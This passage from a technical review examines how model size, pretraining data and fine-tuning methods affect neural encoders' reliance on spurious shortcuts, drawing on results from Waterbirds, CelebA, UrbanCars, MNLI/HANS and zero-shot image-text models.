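*d* is the number of inputs in each of the core and spurious parts, *n* is the number of training examples and *p* is the number of random features. The constants μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. Even if λ is zero, the first term remains, so the large model behaves as though it had a penalty and learns the shortcut. In a simulation with *d* = 400 and *n* = 2,000, the common activation function tanh gave an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the model clearly relied on the shortcut. With a nearly linear activation function, the effective penalty was 0.005 and the model hardly relied on the shortcut.

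The remaining term does not contain *p*, so once the model is far larger than its training set, adding parameters should make little difference to its reliance on shortcuts. This agrees with the high worst-group errors that Sagawa and colleagues found at every size under ordinary training. But it gives no reason to expect the improvement with size that encoders showed on HANS.

### What the models leave out

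These theories leave out pretraining. They treat the quality of the core feature as a fixed property of the data, so a larger model differs only in how many features or layers it can fit to that data. But a pretrained encoder has already learned features before fine-tuning, and a larger one may have learned better ones. In the worked example, reducing the number of images with a misleading core feature from 160 to 20 means that using the core feature requires a smaller norm than using the shortcut, even though the number of counterexamples stays the same. If larger encoders represent sentence structure or animal shapes more cleanly, the preference for small norms would therefore favour those features over shortcuts.

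Pretraining could just as well make the shortcut easier to extract, because an encoder trained on photographs learns about lawns and lakes as well as birds. Hermann and colleagues found that making the background less available, for instance by removing its colour, also changed how much networks pretrained on ImageNet relied on it. The effect of pretraining depends on how it changes the ease of extracting the shortcut relative to the intended feature, which the theories above do not predict.

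The experiments on photographs also leave the question open, because neither compared a small pretrained encoder with a large one. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues kept one pretrained network fixed and enlarged the random layer above it, so every model received the same information about birds and backgrounds. On CelebA, they varied the width of a network trained from scratch.

Fine-tuning also differs from the training that the theorems describe. It changes the encoder's features, whereas random features stay fixed, and it usually stops after a few passes through the data, long before a classifier approaches the max-margin solution. Real encoders may also all lie on the same side of the boundary between small and overparameterised models. Even BERT-tiny has about 11 parameters per MNLI training pair, though it may still be unable to fit every pair. If BERT-base and BERT-large are both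 well past the boundary, a theory about crossing it cannot explain the difference between them.

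## Worst-group accuracy across model sizes

The theoretical models leave out pretraining, so they can't predict what happens when a developer replaces a small pretrained encoder with a large one. Several research groups have tried this on datasets with a known shortcut and measured accuracy on the group where the encoders do worst.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars

In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the shortcut is the background. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, list the number of training images in each group:

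| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of these images. The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are the counterexamples.

In CelebA, where the usual label is blond hair and the shortcut is gender, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. Gender is mainly useful for predicting that men are not blond, because women with and without blond hair are both common. A classifier that never labels a man as blond is right about nearly all the men but has zero accuracy on blond men, the worst group. Some studies use other CelebA labels, such as grey hair or lipstick, so two results on CelebA may concern different tasks.

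UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and a second object. The label is the car's type, either urban, such as a compact, or country, such as a pickup. Each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or rural scene, with a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. Two car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of object give eight groups. To do well on pickups in city streets beside traffic lights, a classifier can't rely on either shortcut.

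### Pretrained networks under ordinary training

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained networks of many sizes with the ordinary loss, which counts every example equally. They varied depth in two families of convolutional networks, ResNet and VGG, and width in ResNet-18 and MobileNet. For text, they varied both the depth and width of BERT. They trained each network until it fitted all or nearly all the training data, and repeated the experiments after reshuffling the data.

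Larger pretrained networks had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 cut the worst-group error by about 18%. Larger pretrained BERTs also did better on MultiNLI (MNLI), where models can use negation as a shortcut because words such as "never" in the second sentence often occur with a contradiction. The worst group is entailed pairs with a negation, which make up 1,483 of the 205,357 training pairs.

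Model size made no clear difference on CelebA, whether the task was to predict blond hair or to predict lipstick with earrings as a shortcut. Larger size neither helped nor harmed networks trained from scratch on any of the datasets.

Ordinary training still left worst-group accuracy low. Pham and colleagues compared some of their results with published scores for group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on the worst group and needs group labels for the training data:

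| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 39.5% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 58.4% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 77.7% |

They recommend larger pretrained models for cases where group labels are unavailable, and group DRO where they are available.

### Why extra parameters hurt in one study and helped in another

Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing model size lowered worst-group accuracy only when the loss gave small groups extra weight. Pham and colleagues always used the ordinary loss, so their models had no benefit from reweighting that extra parameters could cancel.

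The improvement they saw seems to come from pretraining. Unlike Sagawa and colleagues, they fine-tuned whole networks, each pretrained at its own size, so a larger network could start with a better representation of birds or faces. Without pretraining, the improvement disappeared. When they enlarged only a random layer on top of a fixed pretrained network, as Sagawa and colleagues had done, worst-group error on Waterbirds stayed near 50% once the layer had more than 1,000 features.

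Training choices still matter for pretrained networks. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional network, and five sizes of BERT, with 3.4 to 101 million parameters. They balanced the classes (landbirds and waterbirds, for example), which doesn't require group labels. One method, subsetting, discards examples from the larger class until the classes are the same size. Another, upsampling, keeps all the data but draws examples from the smaller class more often.

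When classes were balanced with a suitable method, worst-group accuracy generally rose with model size, by up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among models that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, it stayed flat or fell. It fell most steeply on CivilComments, where models classify online comments as toxic or not and can use mentions of groups such as women or Muslims as a shortcut. MultiNLI needs no balancing because its classes are already equal in size, and larger BERT models did much better on it, as Pham and colleagues also found.

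The suitable method for balancing classes depends on whether the counterexamples are in the larger or smaller class. Waterbirds has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird. Subsetting, which here discards landbirds at random until the classes are equal, would leave about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and it lowered worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, subsetting discards only people without blond hair, so it keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data. Upsampling CelebA instead shows the network the same blond men repeatedly, and worst-group accuracy collapsed during training, probably because the network memorised them. LaBonte and colleagues trained on CelebA for about three times as long as usual, and stopping early appears to lessen the collapse.

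They also reran the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues. On Waterbirds, class balancing greatly increased the benefit of model size. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at all sizes, but larger ResNets still did no better than smaller ones. Larger ConvNeXt-V2 models did improve on CelebA, so the lack of improvement with size there is partly specific to ResNets.

### The amount of pretraining data

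*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) compared three sizes of vision transformer on Waterbirds, pretrained on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, which has roughly ten times as many images. The two sets of transformers have the same architecture, but those pretrained on ImageNet-1k, called DeiT, were also trained with stronger random alterations of the pretraining images. The last column gives results from a test with swapped backgrounds.

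| Encoder | Parameters | Pretraining | Average accuracy | Worst group | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 5.6 million | ImageNet-21k | 89.5 | 71.7 | 77.6 |
| ViT-Small | 21.8 million | ImageNet-21k | 96.3 | 85.5 | 93.3 |
| ViT-Base | 86.1 million | ImageNet-21k | 96.8 | 89.3 | 93.9 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 5.6 million | ImageNet-1k | 83.4 | 41.8 | 71.1 |
| DeiT-Small | 21.8 million | ImageNet-1k | 84.5 | 46.7 | 74.3 |
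| DeiT-Base | 86.1 million | ImageNet-1k | 85.9 | 44.6 | 71.9 |

With the larger pretraining dataset, worst-group accuracy rises by almost 18 points from the smallest encoder to the largest. With the smaller dataset, it rises by five points and then falls by two, even though average accuracy keeps rising. The pretraining data and the recipe that came with it together make a difference of 45 points for the largest encoder, far more than size does.

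ViT-Base was fine-tuned for 2,000 steps and the smaller transformers for 1,000, but the extra steps are unlikely to explain its lead over ViT-Small. At 512 images per step, 1,000 steps are about 107 passes through the data, and in a separate run ViT-Small's accuracy on the counterexamples had levelled off after 50 passes. ViT-Tiny's low test score partly reflects a failure to fit the training data, since it got only 82% of its worst training group right.

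Ghosal and Li later extended the study to more model families, including other vision transformers (Swin, RVT and PVT) and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from the smallest model in each family to the largest. It includes BiT, a convolutional network that the 2022 paper had already compared with ViT.

| Family | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k |
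|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 76.2 → 80.8 → 82.5 | 65.1 → 69.8 → 69.6 |
| Swin | 78.5 → 83.2 → 87.5 | 50.7 → 62.5 → 61.7 |
| BiT | 75.1 → 77.5 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 64.9 → 60.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 69.6 → 74.2 → 76.7 | 63.2 → 67.6 → 66.1 |
| RVT | – | 48.2 → 67.8 → 66.5 |
| PVT | – | 34.5 → 49.2 → 57.5 → 56.9 |

Every family pretrained on ImageNet-21k improves with each increase in model size. With ImageNet-1k, most families improve at first, but in all seven, including DeiT, the largest model is slightly worse than the next largest. Most of these drops are small enough to be chance individually, but it is probably not a coincidence that all seven families show one. This suggests that a larger encoder needs more pretraining data before its size helps on the worst group. When Ghosal and Li trained ViT and BiT on Waterbirds with no pretraining, models of every size fitted the training data perfectly but scored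 0.1% or less on the worst test group.

However, more pretraining data does not protect against every shortcut. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to traces of the camera and of image compression than those pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The study did not compare model sizes.

The fine-tuning method can also affect worst-group accuracy as much as model size does. Randomly altering the training images, such as by rotating them or changing their colours, raised DeiT-III-Small's accuracy from 76.2% to 81.2%, slightly above that of DeiT-III-Medium trained without these changes. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised DeiT-III-Small's accuracy slightly but lowered the smallest BiT's from 75.1% to 40.8%.

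On CelebA, with grey hair as the label and gender as the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose with size for transformers under both kinds of pretraining, from 88.6% to 94.1% with ImageNet-21k and from 85.7% to 88.0% with ImageNet-1k. Counterexamples are less scarce in this task, since about a fifth of the grey-haired people are women. The results for BiT with ImageNet-1k are not reliable enough to use, because the two reported versions show opposite trends despite identical average accuracies. From the smallest model to the largest, Ghosal and colleagues reported worst-group accuracies of 90.9%, 90.2% and 88.3%, while Ghosal and Li reported 83.1%, 84.9% and 88.3%.

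### Swapping the background

Worst-group accuracy can rise because an encoder recognises birds better or because it relies less on the background. To separate the two, Ghosal and colleagues pasted each bird onto both a land and a water background, making 11,788 pairs of images, and measured

consistency = correct predictions that stay the same on the other background ÷ all correct predictions

A classifier that uses only the background is never consistent, because its answer changes whenever the background does. Consistency is meaningful only alongside accuracy, though, since a classifier that calls every bird a landbird is always consistent.

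For ViT, consistency rises from 77.6% with the tiny encoder to 93.3% with the small one, but only to 93.9% with the base encoder. Worst-group accuracy still rises by 3.8 points from small to base. The improvement from tiny to small seems to reflect a real drop in reliance on the background, but much of the improvement from small to base may come from better recognition of birds. The DeiT encoders show no lasting improvement on either measure.

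When BiT is pretrained on ImageNet-21k, its consistency rises with size from 88.9% to 92.9%, almost the level of ViT-Base. Yet the largest BiT model scores nine points lower than ViT-Base on the worst group, which shows that models with similar consistency can differ in worst-group accuracy. That BiT model has 211 million parameters, more than twice as many as ViT-Base, so parameter count is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy across architectures.

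The background swap is the most direct evidence here for the reliance claim, because it changes the shortcut and leaves the core feature alone. But the number of pairs, 11,788, is also the number of photographs in the collection that supplied the birds for Waterbirds, so the pairs probably include birds that the encoders saw during fine-tuning. An encoder could predict consistently on those birds because it had memorised them.

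In another test, Ghosal and colleagues gave the classifiers scenes of land and water with no bird and checked whether their confidence scores could separate these from pictures of birds. They measured this with AUROC, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect separation. AUROC rose with model size for ViT, from 71.6 to 87.0 and 91.0, but fell slightly for BiT, from 63.4 to 59.5 and 59.0. The larger BiT models' predictions changed less often when the background changed, but their confidence scores were no better at separating empty scenes from pictures of birds.

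### What the frozen encoders already contain

If larger encoders represent birds more clearly before fine-tuning, a simple classifier on top of the frozen encoder should do better as the encoder grows. Ghosal and Li tested this with encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21k:

| Encoder | Worst group in training, frozen | Worst group in testing, frozen | Worst group in testing, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
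| ViT-Tiny | 13.2 | 0.1 | 71.7 |
| ViT-Small | 39.3 | 35.9 | 85.5 |
| ViT-Base | 80.3 | 68.3 | 89.3 |
| BiT, smallest | 98.0 | 62.1 | 75.1 |
| BiT, middle | 98.2 | 64.9 | 77.5 |
| BiT, largest | 100 | 68.3 | 80.5 |

They conclude that strong pretrained features alone don't explain ViT's robustness, because fine-tuning improves accuracy so much. That is right about the level of accuracy, but the gap between model sizes is larger when the encoders are frozen. ViT-Base leads ViT-Tiny by 68 points when frozen and by 18 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning apparently closes most of this gap for the smaller transformers.

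The result supports the idea that a larger pretrained encoder makes the core feature easier to use, but the test doesn't isolate that effect. A larger transformer also produces a longer vector, which gives the added classifier more weights to fit the exceptions. The training column shows that the classifier on ViT-Tiny could not fit most of the worst group. BiT's classifiers fitted nearly all the training examples at every size, and the largest BiT encoder leads the smallest by only six points.

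### Fewer counterexamples

Ghosal and colleagues also cut the number of waterbirds on land in the training data from 56 images to as few as five. They compared ViT-Small with the smallest BiT, which has about the same number of parameters. Worst-group accuracy fell for both, but faster for BiT, which was close to guessing once 90% of these images were removed. They infer that ViT's advantage comes from generalising better from these counterexamples. Because they used only one size from each family, the experiment does not show whether larger encoders need fewer counterexamples.

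A later experiment by Ghosal and Li also varied size, but it removed images from all four groups in equal proportion, so the number of counterexamples fell while their share of the data stayed at 5%. All the encoders were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The table gives worst-group accuracy from the smallest encoder to the largest.

| Training images | Counterexamples | DeiT-III | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|
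| 4,795 | 240 | 76.2 → 80.8 → 82.5 | 75.1 → 77.5 → 80.5 |
| 1,199 | 60 | 63.7 → 67.2 → 71.7 | 63.1 → 65.2 → 62.1 |
| 480 | 25 | 54.9 → 58.3 → 60.6 | 49.3 → 53.4 → 52.2 |

The larger DeiT-III models keep their advantage at every dataset size, while the largest BiT loses its lead. But larger models don't make up for having less data, since the largest DeiT-III with 1,199 images does worse than the smallest with 4,795.

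With 1,199 images, DeiT-III's average accuracy falls from 90.1% to 87.6% as the model grows, while its worst-group accuracy rises by eight points, narrowing the gap between them from 26 points to 16. Better recognition of birds in general would have raised both accuracies, so this looks more like a change in which feature the model uses.

### Image-text models without fine-tuning

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) ran a much broader comparison in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* and found a weaker effect of size. They tested 194 publicly available image-text models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Image-text models, such as CLIP, have an image encoder and a text encoder trained together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors.

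These models can classify images without fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot classification. The researcher writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a pickup car", and encodes it. The model then assigns each image to the class whose phrase has the most similar vector:

predicted class = the class *c* with the highest cosine similarity between vector(image) and vector(phrase for *c*)

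For UrbanCars, the phrases named types of car, such as "sedan" and "jeep", and left out the words "urban" and "country", which would have pointed the model to the background.

The table gives Spearman correlations between model size and accuracy. A value of 1 means that ranking the models by size and by accuracy gives the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. Accuracy is averaged over all images for ImageNet and is worst-group accuracy for the other two datasets. The alternative phrases are 80 general templates written for ImageNet, such as "a bad photo of the [class]".

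| Factor | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Parameters, alternative phrases | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Amount of training data, alternative phrases | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Larger models are clearly better on ImageNet and somewhat better on the worst CelebA group, but size is almost unrelated to performance on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars result depends partly on how the phrases are worded. With the alternative phrases, the correlation is 0.19, which is weak but too large to attribute to chance with 194 models.

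Larger models are often trained on more data and have newer designs, so Sarridis and colleagues also picked 11 sets of models that differ in size but share a family, training data, image resolution and patch size. Comparing every pair within each set gives 26 comparisons.

| Dataset | Average change with a larger model | Up | Down | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +2.6 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
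| CelebA, worst group | −0.6 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | −4.2 | 12 | 13 | 1 |

The average drop of 4.2 points on UrbanCars does not mean that larger models are generally worse. Almost as many comparisons went up as down. The drop comes from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, whose nine comparisons average −14.9 points. The other 17 average +1.5. The individual sets show how erratic the scores are:

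| Models, smallest to largest | ImageNet | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP on LAION-2B | 75.2 → 77.9 → 77.5 → 80.1 | 72.8 → 48.8 → 70.0 → 78.4 |
| CLIPA on DataComp-1B, 224-pixel images | 79.6 → 81.5 → 82.7 | 52.8 → 79.2 → 58.4 |
| SigLIP2, 256-pixel images | 79.3 → 82.3 → 84.5 | 82.4 → 34.4 → 50.4 |
| CLIP on MetaCLIP2, 224-pixel images | 73.1 → 79.9 | 46.1 → 52.0 |
| CLIP on MetaCLIP2, 378-pixel images | 82.3 → 83.0 | 76.8 → 31.2 |

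Swings of 20 to 48 points are too large to be explained by sampling error. Nearly all the UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.8, which implies about 125 test images in a group and a standard error of around four points.

A more likely cause is that zero-shot classification has no training step to set the balance between the classes. A model could make no use of the background or the added object but still place most cars slightly closer to the country phrases. If it classified 95% of country cars and 50% of urban cars correctly in every setting, its worst-group accuracy would be 50%. A small change in the model or the wording could shift the balance between the classes and change the score a lot. Worst-group accuracy alone can't distinguish this problem from reliance on the scene.

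On UrbanCars, the rank correlation between model size and accuracy is 0.52 when the background and the added object both match the car. It is 0.49 when only the background conflicts, 0.25 when only the object does, and 0.16 when both do. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models make more use of context, which helps when the context matches the car but not when it misleads. The correlations fit that explanation, but they don't show how much accuracy differs between models. The same pattern could arise if larger models improved on every group, but less predictably on the conflicting images. A misleading object weakens the correlation far more than a misleading background does, and Waterbirds has no such object, so good results there may not carry over to UrbanCars.

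### Data size and curation in image-text models

The amount of training data predicts accuracy more reliably than model size does. Its correlation with accuracy is between 0.50 and 0.61 in every group of UrbanCars images, including those where both shortcuts are misleading.

Sarridis and colleagues also stress curation, the selection of better image-caption pairs. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated set of about two billion pairs, average 78.7% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the researchers describe as unfiltered, average 54.1%. They attribute the 25-point difference to curation alone, but the averages cover different model families, so other differences between the models may contribute.

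Other pairs of datasets do not show the same benefit. Models average 62.0% on UrbanCars whether they were trained on the filtered DataComp-1B or on CommonPool-1B, which is unfiltered and about the same size, even though the filtered data give much better results on CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%) and ImageNet. Models trained on the curated MetaCLIP-400M average 47.5% on UrbanCars, while those trained on the loosely filtered LAION-400M average 60.3%. When the researchers matched models by family, resolution and patch size, larger and curated datasets did tend to give better results, but how much better varied with the architecture.

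Worst-group accuracy also depends on how finely a vision transformer divides the image into patches. In seven matched comparisons, increasing patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average but raised it by 1.6 points on CelebA. Patch size barely changes the number of parameters, so a comparison by parameter count would miss this effect.

### Comparing fine-tuned and zero-shot results

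The zero-shot results are compatible with the gains on Waterbirds because the two tests measure different things. In a fine-tuning experiment, the researcher knows how strongly the shortcut predicts the label and how many counterexamples the training data contains. A larger encoder can do better by learning more from the 56 waterbirds on land. A zero-shot model is not trained on the task's data, so any reliance on the background must come from pretraining on web images, where nobody controls how often pickups appear in the countryside.

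When a model is fine-tuned on CelebA, the scarcity of blond men in the training set encourages the classifier to rely on gender. Zero-shot models are not trained on that set, and most of those in the matched comparisons classify between 79% and 88% of the worst group correctly, compared with the 58% that Pham and colleagues report for ordinary fine-tuning. A high zero-shot score is therefore weak evidence that the same encoder would avoid the gender shortcut after fine-tuning on CelebA.

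Tests of fine-tuned models are closer to how developers use encoders such as BERT, and they are better for measuring how size affects learning from counterexamples. Zero-shot tests are better for finding associations already built in by pretraining, provided that the researcher separates them from the effects of wording and class balance. To compare the two directly, researchers could fine-tune the image encoders from the 11 matched sets on UrbanCars and repeat the test on the same eight groups. If size then helped, the erratic zero-shot scores would probably reflect how the models match images to phrases. If size still did not help, the difference from Waterbirds would more likely come from the second shortcut in UrbanCars.

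## Experiments that change what the model is trained on

Comparing two sizes of encoder can show that the larger one makes fewer shortcut errors, but not why. To find out, researchers have to change something else, such as the fine-tuning examples, the amount of pretraining text or the training objective, and measure how the errors change.

### Removing counterexamples from the fine-tuning data

On HANS, the test set in which shared words suggest the wrong answer, pretrained encoders do better than encoders without pretraining. Varied pretraining text may let an encoder handle sentence patterns missing from the fine-tuning data. Pretraining may also help the encoder learn from the counterexamples that the fine-tuning data do contain. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) tested these explanations by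 deleting the counterexamples.

They first fine-tuned two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, plus a BERT-base with random starting weights, on MNLI and on the Quora question pairs. They trained for 20 epochs and kept the version that scored best on ordinary validation data. The table gives average accuracy over five seeds.

| Encoder | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
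| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, the large encoder scores 8.9 points higher than the base encoder for BERT and 3.0 points higher for RoBERTa. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa, which was pretrained on ten times as much text, adds 11.6 points at base size and 5.7 at large size. Some of the apparent effect of size may come from the training settings. Tu and colleagues used batches of 32 examples for the base encoders and 16 for the large ones, so the large encoders received twice as many weight updates per epoch, and longer training also raises HANS accuracy.

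On PAWS, BERT-large gains 4.0 points over BERT-base, while RoBERTa-large loses 3.1 points with a standard deviation of 4.8. Every encoder scores far below the 72% it would get by labelling every pair a non-paraphrase. BERT without pretraining beats pretrained BERT-base, probably because it guesses more crudely and so labels more pairs as non-paraphrases, which is usually correct on PAWS.

Tu and colleagues then looked for HANS-like counterexamples in MNLI. They found 727 non-entailment pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.) To remove such evidence, Tu and colleagues ranked all the non-entailment pairs by

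overlap = share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise

and deleted increasing numbers of pairs from the top of the list. As a control, they deleted equal numbers of random training examples.

Random deletion left HANS accuracy unchanged, but deleting high-overlap pairs lowered it for every encoder. Deleting 6.4% of the data this way left most pretrained encoders close to chance, like those without pretraining. This supports the second explanation, because pretraining did not stop the encoders from relying on a shortcut when the fine-tuning data contained few counterexamples to it.

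However, 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap. Most of the deleted pairs must therefore have had only partial overlap, and the encoders had apparently learned from those too. RoBERTa-large performed slightly better than the others as counterexamples became scarcer. This hints that size helps, but RoBERTa-large was also pretrained on more text than either BERT.

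### Why some counterexamples help more than others

The Quora data contain 247 PAWS-like counterexamples (non-paraphrases made of the same words), yet the encoders still did badly on PAWS. Tu and colleagues suspected that the patterns in PAWS take more examples to learn. They fine-tuned encoders directly on up to 11,990 pairs from either HANS or PAWS. Accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly on PAWS, reaching only about 90% with all the training pairs. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex structures. HANS also uses a limited set of templates, so an encoder can reach 100% by learning them.

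They also tried multi-task learning, which trains one encoder on several datasets at once. When they combined the Quora data with natural language inference data, PAWS accuracy rose from 36.1% to 45.9% for BERT-base and from 42.6% to 51.7% for RoBERTa-base. They then deleted examples from the combined training data for BERT-base:

| Deleted examples | PAWS accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9 |
| 228 random Quora pairs | 44.3 |
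| 228 Quora counterexamples | 38.2 |
| 727 random MNLI pairs | 45.0 |
| 727 MNLI counterexamples | 44.3 |

Removing 228 of the 364,000 Quora pairs eliminated most of the benefit of the extra datasets. This is stronger evidence than the HANS experiment because the change is so small and deleting pairs at random had much less effect. The extra datasets evidently helped the encoder learn from the counterexamples in the Quora data but didn't substitute for them. But the experiment used only one size of encoder, so it doesn't show whether a larger one would need fewer counterexamples.

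The results on HANS only partly fit the explanation that counterexamples drive the improvement. About 85% of the 727 MNLI counterexamples concern lexical overlap rather than the subsequence or constituent shortcuts. Consistent with this, multi-task learning raised BERT-base's accuracy by 13.7 points on the lexical-overlap part of HANS but by only 2.8 on the constituent part and 0.4 on the subsequence part. RoBERTa-base, however, beats BERT-base by 11 to 13 points on all three parts. Tu and colleagues describe this gain as mainly on lexical overlap, but more pretraining helped almost equally with the shortcuts that have few counterexamples.

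### Learning counterexamples takes longer

Accuracy on the ordinary MNLI and Quora validation data stopped improving after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. To see why, Tu and colleagues tracked BERT-base's performance on non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap. Its training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on similar validation pairs levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for validation pairs in general.

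With longer training, BERT got better even at counterexamples it had not seen, whereas the overparameterised models of Sagawa and colleagues memorised theirs. Tu and colleagues leave open why pretrained encoders do not overfit to these rare examples. An answer would help explain why larger encoders often improve on shortcut tests even though theory gives reasons to expect the opposite.

Bandel and colleagues contrast their results with this study by Tu and colleagues, which they describe as finding only marginal benefits from larger models and longer training. That description fits the PAWS results, but on HANS Tu and colleagues report improvements of 5 to 10 points from larger models and more pretraining data. Both studies find that model size and training length matter, but they differ on how consistently.

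A model may still rely on shortcuts even if different training data improve its OOD accuracy. *Think Twice* (2023) measured how strongly question-answering models relied on several biased features. More parameters and more pretraining data mostly reduced this reliance, although RoBERTa-large was an exception for one feature. But models trained on the OOD datasets still showed more bias than people do. These models could have learned shortcuts that work on those datasets, so a higher OOD score would be weak evidence that larger encoders generalise better because they rely on the right features.

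### Having a feature and preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, changed the amount of pretraining text instead of the fine-tuning data. They tested whether an encoder that can recognise a linguistic feature will also use it rather than a simpler surface feature that fits the training labels equally well. They paired each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, making 20 classification tasks.

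| Linguistic features | Surface features |
|---|---|
| Contains an irregular past-tense verb | Begins with "the" |
| Contains an adjective | Exceeds a certain length |
| Uses a control construction | Contains "the" |
| Has a main verb ending in "-ing" | Has "the" before "a" |
| | Has capitals in the style of a title |

In a control construction, such as "Sue is eager to sleep", Sue is both the person who is eager and the person who would sleep. "Sue is likely to sleep" looks similar but means only that her sleeping is likely.

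In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains "the", while every sentence labelled 0 has neither property. An encoder can fit these labels perfectly with either rule. The test sentences separate the two, because those with an "-ing" main verb no longer contain "the", and the others do. Warstadt and colleagues scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation between the encoder's answers and the linguistic labels. If the encoder is equally accurate on both labels, this simplifies to

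linguistic bias score = 2 × accuracy − 1

where accuracy is a fraction between 0 and 1. An encoder that always follows the linguistic rule scores 1, and one that always follows the surface rule scores −1. One that follows the linguistic rule 90% of the time scores 0.8.

A low score alone could mean that the encoder can't recognise "-ing" main verbs. Warstadt and colleagues therefore ran control tests, in which only one feature predicted the label, and excluded results where the encoder scored below 0.7 on the relevant control. An encoder that passes the control but follows "the" in the ambiguous task can detect the linguistic feature but relies on the shortcut. When an encoder fails HANS, the result doesn't show whether it lacks the necessary knowledge of sentence structure or has that knowledge but doesn't use it.

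They also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples that supported only the linguistic rule. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so a model could not succeed just by recognising a template.

The researchers pretrained three RoBERTa models on each of four amounts of text and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned the 13 encoders 3,471 times across all the tasks and settings.

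| Pretraining words | Parameters | Preference without counterexamples | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 45 million | Surface | Incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million | 125 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | 125 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | 125 million | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
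| About 30 billion | 125 million | Mixed, often linguistic | Already starting at 0% |

Most encoders passed most of the control tests almost perfectly, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words often failed to recognise adjectives and control constructions. So the encoders could represent all four linguistic features by 100 million words, but showed no general preference for them even after a billion. The public RoBERTa-base used linguistic rules more often than the others did, though it still used the surface rule in many cases.

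The encoders' preference for linguistic features also depended on the shortcut. Most encoders did not rely on sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred title-style capitals to the linguistic features. When the linguistic rule concerned irregular verbs and the shortcut was capitals, the encoders pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words learned the linguistic rule reliably only when counterexamples made up 1% of the training data. The public encoder needed only 0.1%, or 10 examples out of 10,000. When the shortcut was the presence of "the", the public encoder usually followed the linguistic rule without any counterexamples.

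This experiment does not directly test the effect of model size. The encoders all had 125 million parameters, except those pretrained on 1 million words, which were smaller. In the last comparison, the sources of the text differ as well as the amount. Warstadt and colleagues used Wikipedia and books, while the public RoBERTa had also been pretrained on news, web pages and stories.

Their thresholds help make sense of the results of Tu and colleagues. The 727 complete-overlap counterexamples in MNLI are about 0.19% of its training data, and the 247 in the Quora data are about 0.07%. In the experiment by Warstadt and colleagues, encoders pretrained on a billion words switched rules as the share of counterexamples rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. The tasks are too different for the same thresholds to apply, but near a threshold, a modest change in pretraining or in the number of counterexamples could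 have a large effect on the results of a shortcut test.

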